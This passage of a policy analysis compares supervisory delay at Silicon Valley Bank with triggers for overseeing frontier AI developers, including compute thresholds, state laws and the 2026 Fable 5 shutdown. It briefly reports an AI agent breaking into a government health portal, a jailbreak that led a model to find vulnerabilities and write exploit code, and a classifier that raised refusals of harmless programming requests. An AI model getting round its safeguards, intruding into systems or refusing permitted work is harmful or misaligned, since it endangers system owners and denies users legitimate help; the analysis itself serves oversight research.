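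The early-intervention rule is harder to judge. Congress wanted it to use capital and forward-looking measures such as liquidity, and set a deadline of January 2012. Officials have two serious objections. A bank that expects punishment for falling below a liquidity requirement may hoard liquid assets when it should use them to pay depositors. And if a fall in a market price triggers an automatic penalty, traders may try to push the price down. The rule might also have missed Silicon Valley Bank, because it is meant for the same large groups as the enhanced prudential standards, and the 2018 law raised the threshold for those standards. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter of 25 June to Federal Reserve Chair Kevin Warsh, again lists the rule as a priority. It also notes that the Federal Reserve had implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025, although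 it had implemented all the recommendations GAO made five years earlier.

Deadlines for enforcement would have been a simpler repair. The Federal Reserve aims to prepare some routine enforcement actions within 50 days but has no time limit for complex ones. It was also slow to act on another large institution, which waited about ten months for an informal action after being downgraded in June 2022. The OCC's policy is to present a proposed action, whenever possible, within 180 days of the start of the examination that found the problem. On that timetable, the governance examination that began in March 2022 would have led to a draft agreement by September, more than five months before Silicon Valley Bank failed. If officials had thought the findings of the August 2021 liquidity examination serious enough, it would have led to a draft agreement by February 2022, before interest rates rose.

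The Federal Reserve, unlike the OCC, has to coordinate with state regulators. In 2024 its staff were considering time limits, and they accepted the GAO's separate recommendation to add measurable criteria for escalation. They ran training in 2025 on how to write effective findings. On 7 August 2026 they told the GAO that they were still evaluating their procedures.

### New instructions for examiners

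Bowman's main reform began with a memo to supervisory staff, Aiken and Williams's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2025), dated 29 October. It tells staff to focus on material financial risks and to act early and proportionately. Guynn and Williams's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) replaced it on 21 April 2026 and clarifies some points after feedback from staff. The principles are in force, and several would have changed how supervisors treated Silicon Valley Bank.

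Under the new approach, examiners should give priority to weaknesses that create a significant probability of unusual harm to a bank's finances. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General explains in *The Board's and Reserve Banks' Practices for Following Up* (2026) that the Board told staff in early 2026 to review every open finding against this standard. Staff could keep a finding, close it, drop it or turn it into a non-binding observation. At Silicon Valley Bank, such a review might have removed many of the 13 technology findings, shortening the list for managers and examiners. But in November 2021 examiners would have struggled to show that the six liquidity findings met the standard, because the bank had record profits and a large stock of liquid assets.

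The change to ratings would probably have slowed escalation. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), examiners must now weigh each component of a rating by how much it matters to the bank, without giving management extra weight. In August 2022 supervisors lowered only the management component to 3, and they lowered the bank's overall rating to 3 with it. Under the new principle the overall rating might have stayed at 2, which would have removed the usual grounds for an informal enforcement action. A separate rule of November 2025 lets a large banking group keep its "well managed" status with one "Deficient-1" grade, whereas in 2022 one such grade was enough for Silicon Valley Bank's parent to lose that status.

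Supervisors also now rely more on banks' internal auditors to confirm that a bank has fixed a problem. They do their own checks only if they have rated the auditors unsatisfactory. The inspector general had found delays under the old system, with supervisors taking several months to close five of the six findings it examined from reviews comparing several banks. But an official said that examiners assess a bank's internal audit only about once every three years. At Silicon Valley Bank, examiners discovered only in spring 2022 that the auditors had left the risk function out of their plans for two years. Under the new policy, supervisors might have trusted those auditors to confirm repairs until then. The inspector general suggested that the Board consider assessing auditors more often.

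Two other changes affect liquidity. A senior official must now decide that the benefits outweigh the costs before supervisors conduct an examination that compares several banks. Such comparisons are a good way to notice an outlier, though Silicon Valley Bank was left out of the 2022 liquidity comparison even when these examinations were routine. The October memo also bars supervisors from making a bank place collateral at the discount window in advance as a condition of borrowing later, according to GRC Report's *Federal Reserve Outlines Major Shift in Supervisory Operating Principles*. Silicon Valley Bank did not have the right collateral at the discount window when depositors ran.

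### Reporting doubts to senior officials

Bowman also wants supervision leaders to receive monthly reports on matters where examiners were unsure whether to act, so that difficult decisions don't sit unnoticed with a team or committee. *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that Bowman saw the early Starling findings as support for new reporting practices.

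Monthly reports might have changed some supervisory decisions about Silicon Valley Bank. A senior official who read in several consecutive reports that the bank was exceeding its own interest-rate risk limit might have asked why examiners had not issued a finding. The reports would have added less in November 2021, because Board staff and a System-wide committee already knew about the proposed downgrade and helped postpone it.

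Examiners can also include in a monthly report only the doubts they have. Regional examiners gave the bank's liquidity the top rating year after year, and in August 2022 supervisors accepted the managers' explanation for an $18 billion shortfall. If they felt sure of those judgements, they would not have reported either one.

### Fewer regions, higher thresholds and fewer staff

In October 2026 the Federal Reserve announced that it would reorganise supervision into five regions that follow state lines, each under one leader (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Bowman told Congress in December that the restructuring, which is still under way, should match authority to accountability. This addresses one cause of the supervisors' delay. A regional leader with clear authority could have decided in autumn 2022 that the memorandum was ready to send. The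 California regulator would still have had to review it, so the new structure would have shortened the wait for approval but not eliminated it.

The Board is also preparing a proposal to adjust its own fixed-dollar thresholds every five years for inflation and economic growth, according to EconoTimes, so banks would have to be larger before some rules apply. The effect on this bank would have been small. If the $100 billion threshold had risen by an assumed 5 percent a year from 2018, it would have been about $116 billion in 2021. On quarter-end figures, the group's four-quarter average would have crossed it one quarter later than it crossed $100 billion. Larger increases would cause longer delays. Indexing keeps a threshold from tightening as prices rise, but it doesn't address a bank that doubles in size in a year.

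The Board will also now average the results of its two latest annual stress tests when it sets a large bank's capital buffer. This makes the requirement steadier but adds a lag, because half the result for a bank whose risks are growing quickly will come from a year when it was smaller or safer. Silicon Valley Bank failed before its first such test, so averaging would not have affected it. In September regulators also raised the size limit for examining a healthy bank every 18 months instead of every 12, from $3 billion to $6 billion. That could free some examiners for larger banks.

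In late 2025 Bowman also announced that the Board's supervision division would shrink by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. If the total work stayed the same, each remaining person would have about 43 percent more to do (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43), close to the 41 percent rise in assets per supervisor between 2016 and 2022. However, the cut falls on Board staff in Washington, while the examiners who visited Silicon Valley Bank worked for the San Francisco Reserve Bank.

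Board staff were often slow to approve posts, ratings and enforcement actions, but their surveillance team flagged the bank's unrealised losses early. A smaller division could speed up supervision if it gives up some approvals. If it keeps them all, the queue will probably get longer. Cuts to surveillance would remove one of the few parts of the system that gave a timely warning.

### Will a narrower focus speed up action?

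In a Federal Reserve (2025) press release, Bowman said the new approach was "not about narrowing our focus" but about "sharpening it". Her supporters can point to 2022, when examiners concentrated on governance and put off the interest-rate review. An examiner with fewer minor findings to follow up and an instruction to put financial risk first would have been more likely to study the bank's bonds that spring. A single regional leader could then have approved a response sooner.

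The opposing view is that the reforms recreate the conditions of 2018 to 2021, when, by staff accounts, there was an unwritten demand for more evidence. Now a higher standard for findings is written down, and the Board has fewer people to help meet it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that the April update favours the banks on balance, in both procedure and substance. If Michael Barr was right that the earlier change of tone delayed action, the current one should delay it too.

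Each view fits a different period in the bank's history. The narrower focus would have helped most from early 2022, when rates were rising and the danger was showing up in financial measures. The higher standard would have done the most harm in 2020 and 2021, when the bank was profitable and its weaknesses were mainly in its planning and its depositors. The earlier period matters more, because changing what the bank bought would still have cost little.

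The two aims are compatible in principle. Supervisors can set a high standard for issuing a finding without setting one for sending an examiner to look, and an examiner who visits early is more likely to find the financial evidence that the new principles require. The overdue guidance on hand-overs and rapid growth could provide for early visits if the Federal Reserve finishes it and keeps enough specialists to make them.

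## What brings an AI developer under closer oversight today?

An American bank has a supervisor from the day it opens. Most AI developers have none, so whether officials examine a developer often depends on a trigger. In December 2026, the main public triggers are the amount of computation used to train a model and, in California and soon New York, the developer's revenue. The European Commission can also designate a model for closer oversight on other grounds. The US federal government has a classified test of how well a model can hack computers, but it used an export-control order, not a published threshold, to force two models off the market in June 2026.

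### What training compute measures

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that a developer uses to train a model. For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model learns from) and used 37 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) for each token. Those figures give about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

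The European Union sets its threshold for closer oversight at 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26. If one of Nvidia's H100 chips sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the European threshold and ten times as long to reach the two states' threshold.

A developer can calculate how much compute it will use before it starts training, so a compute trigger can bring in officials before the model exists. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* lists this early calculation as one advantage of using compute as a measure, along with its link to expensive hardware. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, had to wait for Silicon Valley Bank's average assets to catch up with its growth.

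### The European Union's two routes

The EU's AI Act imposes special duties on developers whose general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, pose "systemic risk". They must test these models, including by trying to defeat their safeguards. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model normally enters this class because its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which creates a presumption under Article 51 that it belongs there. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should estimate the total training computation before their main training run, so the two weeks can start months before release. The total includes later training by the same developer and the computation it uses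 to generate artificial training data. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission can reject the argument.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as belonging to the same class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include test results, the size and quality of the training data, and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU counts as having a high impact on the market. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts.

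The Commission therefore has explicit permission to place a model under closer oversight early, which Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt they lacked. But it is not required to do so, and Article 90, which governs the panel's alerts, sets no deadline for responding to them. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, also has to notice a model that nobody was obliged to report.

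The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can hold a structured dialogue with a developer, demand documents, and evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, but new models get no grace period.

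The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, through a "delegated act". The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, and they can extend that period by another three.

### California and New York add a revenue test

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish basic information about each new model when they release it and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

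The heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. Only they face the law's civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

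This revenue test has a lag much like the one in the bank rules. Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold in late 2026, starts selling it in January 2027 and earns $3 billion that year. It becomes a large developer on 1 January 2028, although its revenue may have passed $500 million by March 2027. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing never becomes a large developer, however capable its models are. The argument for the test is that a young company may not have the staff to publish frameworks and risk summaries.

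New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same thresholds but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. It also requires large developers to file a statement about themselves with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. California has no register of developers, and each developer decides for itself whether California's law applies.

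If a model worries officials in California or New York, they cannot move its developer into a higher class. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. A bill that passed during 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. New York's numerical thresholds are also set in statute. Congress could also weaken both laws. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some state AI laws.

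| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What counts | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP, or the Commission's criteria | Training compute above 10^26; for heavier duties, revenue above $500 million | Same thresholds as California |
| Who reports it | The developer, within two weeks | Nobody; developers apply the test themselves | Large developers, in a filing to the new office |
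| Built-in delay | None on compute; no time limit on designation | None on compute; up to a year on revenue | Same as California, from January 2027 |
| Who can move a developer up without a new law | The Commission | Nobody | Nobody |

### How a model can improve without crossing the line

All three laws count the computation used to train a model. A model's abilities also depend on how well the developer uses that computation and on how long the model works on each answer.

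Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, 20 percent below the European threshold. A year later, it trains a replacement with the same amount of computation and better methods. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress is equivalent to multiplying computation by 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, so the new model performs roughly as well as one trained with 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP using the old methods.

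The developer then trains the model further on mathematics and programming, which adds 5 percent to the total. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques for improving finished models in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023). Most of these techniques raised scores on the relevant tests more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Finally, the developer lets the model reason a hundred times longer before it answers.

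| Step | Training compute the law counts | Rough equivalent with the original methods |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 8.0 × 10^24 | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Replacement with better algorithms | 8.0 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| Further training, at a fivefold gain | 8.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Longer reasoning at the time of use | 8.4 × 10^24 | Higher, by an amount that depends on the task |

The model's recorded training compute is still below 10^25 FLOP, but on some tasks it performs like an older model trained with more than 10^26. The multipliers are uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate a halving time of 5 to 14 months, although even 14 months would put the second row at 1.4 × 10^25. The fivefold gain applies only to particular skills, and multiplying the two gains assumes that they do not overlap.

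DeepSeek did something similar in practice. It trained the base version of V3 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers to practice problems. The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 71 percent on a hard American mathematics competition. It scored 86.7 percent when it answered each question 64 times and gave its most common answer. This training took only about 4 percent as much chip time as V3 had, by DeepSeek's figures, and the total stayed far below every threshold.

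If another company had done that extra training, it would probably have had no developer's duties under EU law. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on those duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

These gaps matter less for the largest developers, whose models have been over the European threshold for years. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. But compute is an imperfect guide to the capabilities of even these developers' models. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate as methods improve. It covers more models that are nowhere near the frontier, and developers need less compute to reach a given level of danger, so dangerous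 models can fall below it.

Tech Policy Press recommends using compute to screen for models that officials should examine, along with tests for dangerous abilities and checks for important changes after training. The EU's designation route allows this, but in California and New York the law doesn't cover a model below the compute threshold, whatever its abilities.

### A classified threshold in Washington

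President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. His administration opposed new restrictions on AI until April 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking.

On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, and can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. They can also help officials choose those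 partners.

This trigger avoids the main weakness of compute because it measures what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. But it covers only one kind of danger. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift in federal policy from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently not trigger closer oversight.

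The order also sets no deadline for officials to answer a developer, and participation is voluntary. Under one clause, the order cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval of new models. A Just Security article argued that a compulsory system would have needed statutory authority. The order did not cite a statute for that purpose.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, listed basic unknowns, including which models the framework covers and who has seen it. A nonprofit that had sued for the documents reached an agreement with the government in September, but in November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that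 the administration had declined to produce key ones. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models have crossed the threshold, or what happened after they did.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government did not wait for the framework before it acted.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2 June | Trump signs the executive order |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
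| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models; Anthropic disables them worldwide |
| 26 June | Commerce lets approved organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 broadly |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer because it was for organisations defending computer systems. Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government before its release. A person close to the company said the government had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

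At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026). The law firm Spencer Fane puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

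In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, Reuters reporter Freifeld wrote three days later. The letter gave no technical details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards.

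Researchers at Amazon discovered the jailbreak, which they used to get Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test.

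Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also led to more refusals of harmless programming requests. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research.

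### An export law with no export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. The department had never used one to keep all foreigners away from an AI model.

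The letter relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods and technology that might reach foreign military intelligence. This second power applies to specified countries, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, but the letter covered foreigners from everywhere. The same essay questions whether using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights, the learned numbers that would let someone run a copy.

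The law firm Mayer Brown reaches a similar view in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of software as outside export controls, and a bill then before Congress would have given it power over some remote access. Commerce's best reply is probably that foreign laboratories can question a model many times and train their own models on its answers, so access gradually transfers the technology. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the rules already exclude merely potential access to a technology.

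On 18 June, members of the House asked the Commerce Department for its evidence and legal basis, including whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process for interim controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Five days later, a customer with employees in Canada sued.

### OpenAI accepts a request

OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without any order. Two White House offices asked it to restrict the model to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which called this the first such request before a release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, after showing the government what the model could do. It released the model broadly 13 days later, once the administration had approved this.

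In its announcement, OpenAI described the limited preview as a short-term step towards wider availability. It objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default, saying that such a process keeps useful tools from customers and from people who defend computer systems.

### Escalation with no steps in between

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July. Asked about Amazon's chief executive, he said the government had made its own assessment of the risk and that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said an "is informed" letter did not require the review by other departments that licence applications get. Asked how the government could make the next developer come forward, he said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of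 the models".

Critics see that answer as proof that the voluntary system is compulsory. Conner, also a vice president at a left-leaning research institute, argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step created a licensing regime but that the steps together amount to one. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he worries mainly that a president could secretly favour some companies over others. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over its military contracts.

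Others wanted a compulsory system with published rules. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argued that the executive order had the right structure but should have been mandatory. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds.

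"Licensing" partly describes what happened. The June letter required a licence for foreign users, and OpenAI waited for approval. But an ordinary licensing system also has a known standard, an application process and a way to appeal, and the public has seen none of these. Two cases in one month are weak evidence of a settled practice, and more evidence is hard to find because the framework is secret.

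Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had a series of milder measures and never went beyond them, whereas Commerce went from cooperative testing to a worldwide shutdown within three days of Fable 5's release. Commerce turned to intermediate steps only as it eased the shutdown. These were access for approved organisations, a repaired safeguard and further testing, and officials could have asked for all of them on 12 June. Mayer Brown also notes that Commerce could publish a control defining the technical features it is worried about, so that every developer would know when the control applies.

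The government had some reason to start with the strongest measure. If foreign intelligence services could have exploited the jailbreak immediately, a request for a plan within 90 days would have been useless. The shutdown was also easier to reverse than a bank closure, because Anthropic still had the model and could switch it back on. That would not be true of a model whose weights were already available for download.

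The interruption still left organisations that were using Mythos 5 to defend their systems without it for two weeks. Companies that find a weakness in someone else's model may also hesitate to report it if a recall is likely. Because Lutnick withdrew the order before any reported court ruling on it, judges may never decide whether Commerce had the power to issue it. The next developer would then have to guess what would trigger such an order and whether it could lawfully refuse.

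## How could AI regulators intensify oversight quickly enough?

AI regulators could save the most time by deciding in advance who will examine a developer, what will trigger an examination and what happens if officials cannot agree. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors decided these things as they went, and issued their first ratings under the large-bank programme 18 months after the hand-over began. Some measures of AI capability could grow more than twentyfold in that time. But faster procedures help little if officials do not hear about a problem. In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, and the prime minister's office learned of it three months later.

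### How far the comparison with banks holds

The bank's supervisors had advantages that few AI regulators have. They could read internal papers and question managers, and they eventually had a dedicated team. Banks report their accounts in a common format every quarter, and examiners had decades of ratings for comparison. The supervisors still acted late, so similar powers alone would not make AI regulators act quickly.

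Outside testers of AI models still depend heavily on developers' consent. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September 2026 under an unpaid agreement. METR (2026) had access to the model over ten business days and tested it on five tasks, and Anthropic could then review and edit the summary. METR had deeper access for a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In the case of Silicon Valley Bank, by contrast, the Federal Reserve decided what to publish.

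Government AI bodies differ widely in their powers. The European Commission's AI Office can compel developers to cooperate. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute began by testing models through agreements with developers. In 2025 the Commission reported that the AI Office had more than 125 people, and the UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff, though both numbers may have changed since.

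AI capability is also harder to track than a balance sheet. It can jump when a developer finishes training a new model, and the developer can use that model internally before anyone outside sees it. A regulator that watched only released models would miss the first months of their use. Regulators therefore have to decide whether to monitor the model, the company or the company's internal use of its models.

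AI regulators have an easier task than bank supervisors in two respects. First, they have few companies to watch. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, few enough for officials to examine them all. Second, closer scrutiny of an AI developer cannot start a bank run. By November 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had to worry that strong public action would cause the failure they wanted to prevent. An AI developer that has to delay a release loses revenue and perhaps its lead, but it will usually survive.

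### The arithmetic of delay

A quantity that doubles every T months grows during a delay of L months by a factor of:

2^(L ÷ T)

Silicon Valley Bank's assets doubled about every 15 months in 2020 and 2021. At that pace, they would have grown 2.3-fold in the 18 months between the start of the hand-over and the first large-bank ratings. (They actually grew less, because deposits stopped rising in early 2022.)

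AI researchers have published doubling times for several measures of capability. The best known is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up since 2024.

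*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a newer measure of how well models design experiments. Each model proposed experiments for eight AI research problems and interpreted the results. The same coding agent ran every experiment, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard.

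Jaffe and Sherburn scored the models in two ways. Compute efficiency compares how much computing the model and the expert needed to reach the same result, so a model that needed 10 hours when the expert needed 20 scores 2. The other score compares their final results, regardless of how much computing each used. The table shows what these doubling times would mean over a short delay and over one as long as the bank's. The four-month row is only an illustration.

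| Measure | Doubling time, months | Growth in 3 months | Growth in 18 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon Valley Bank's assets, 2020–2021 | 15 | 1.1-fold | 2.3-fold |
| TasteVal, final result | 14.6 | 1.2-fold | 2.4-fold |
| METR's time horizon, original trend | 7 | 1.3-fold | 6-fold |
| Illustration | 4 | 1.7-fold | 23-fold |
| TasteVal, compute efficiency since December 2025 | 3.0 | 2-fold | 64-fold |

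The two TasteVal rows come from the same problems. Newer models need far less computing to match an expert, but their final results have improved much more slowly. A regulator who looked at the computing needed would think an 18-month delay intolerable, while one who looked at final results would think it no worse than the delay at the bank.

The faster trend is also uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn's range for the doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which implies between 12-fold and about 1,500-fold growth in 18 months. The trend was less than a year old when they published it, so projecting it over 18 months assumes it will continue for longer than it had existed.

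The same formula can be used to calculate how quickly a regulator would need to work. If it wanted a measure to grow no more than 2.3-fold before it finished its first assessment, it would have 18 months if the measure doubled every 15 months, but only 4.8 months if it doubled every four months. The San Francisco Reserve Bank took about three months to choose a leader for its new team, which would use up more than half of those 4.8 months.

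These figures don't measure risk, which also depends on the safeguards around a model, who can use it and how it tends to behave. A model that is 64 times as efficient at designing experiments is not necessarily 64 times as likely to help someone build a weapon. METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 tests expressly leaves out the model's alignment properties, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended.

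The multiples can mislead even as measures of capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Test tasks are also tidier than real work. According to Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the tasks that OpenAI's models complete reliably inside the company, and 41 times as long for Google.

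For a regulator, then, a doubling time is mainly a guide to how soon its last assessment will be out of date.

### Triggers that look ahead

The stricter rules for Silicon Valley Bank depended on its average size, which took months to catch up with its actual size. A regulator can avoid that lag by using a company's plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. A new company that raises $3 billion in January and budgets half of it for such research that year would be covered at once because of its plans, before it had trained or sold anything. Under California's revenue test, the heavier duties could take years to apply to it.

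Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote their proposal, before Ball joined the White House science office, as an argument for regulating companies instead of models. They make three main points:

- Training compute can miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that reasons before it answers, could outperform many larger ones at programming and mathematics. It would almost certainly have fallen below the threshold in a Californian bill of 2024.
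- Some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet its staff, or run hundreds of small models together. It might also use a powerful model only inside the company, for example to trade on financial markets.
- The companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, so officials would have to revise the trigger less often.

Advocates of regulating AI companies by their research spending cite financial regulation as a precedent, since many financial institutions face different rules depending on their size. Silicon Valley Bank shows the limits of that precedent, because its supervisors were already watching the whole company and still acted too late. Regulating companies would help officials watch the right things, but they would still need a trigger that works early. Research spending is also only a rough proxy for risk,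 since a frugal developer could build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion.

Regulators could also try to forecast what the next model will be able to do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that this looked promising when developers improved models mainly by training them on more data with more computing power, because "scaling laws" roughly predicted the gain. Regulators could track who was buying chips and energy and prepare for the result. Forecasting becomes harder as developers get more of their gains from other methods, such as training models to reason.

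Expert forecasts have also been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. The longest then measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours. In March, Cotra called the software part of her forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If Naam is right about work inside the companies, forecasts for real tasks may also be far too high. A trigger based on forecasts could easily come too late for one skill and years too early for another.

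Measuring how fast models improve may be more reliable than measuring how good they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off. With a doubling time of four months, an error of that size would shift the estimated date on which a model crosses a fixed threshold by almost five months.

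Anthropic's safety policy already includes a threshold based on the speed of AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic will meet the threshold when it sees or expects capabilities to advance twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI doing more of that research. In a filing for its planned share listing, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study of the company, thinks it already has.

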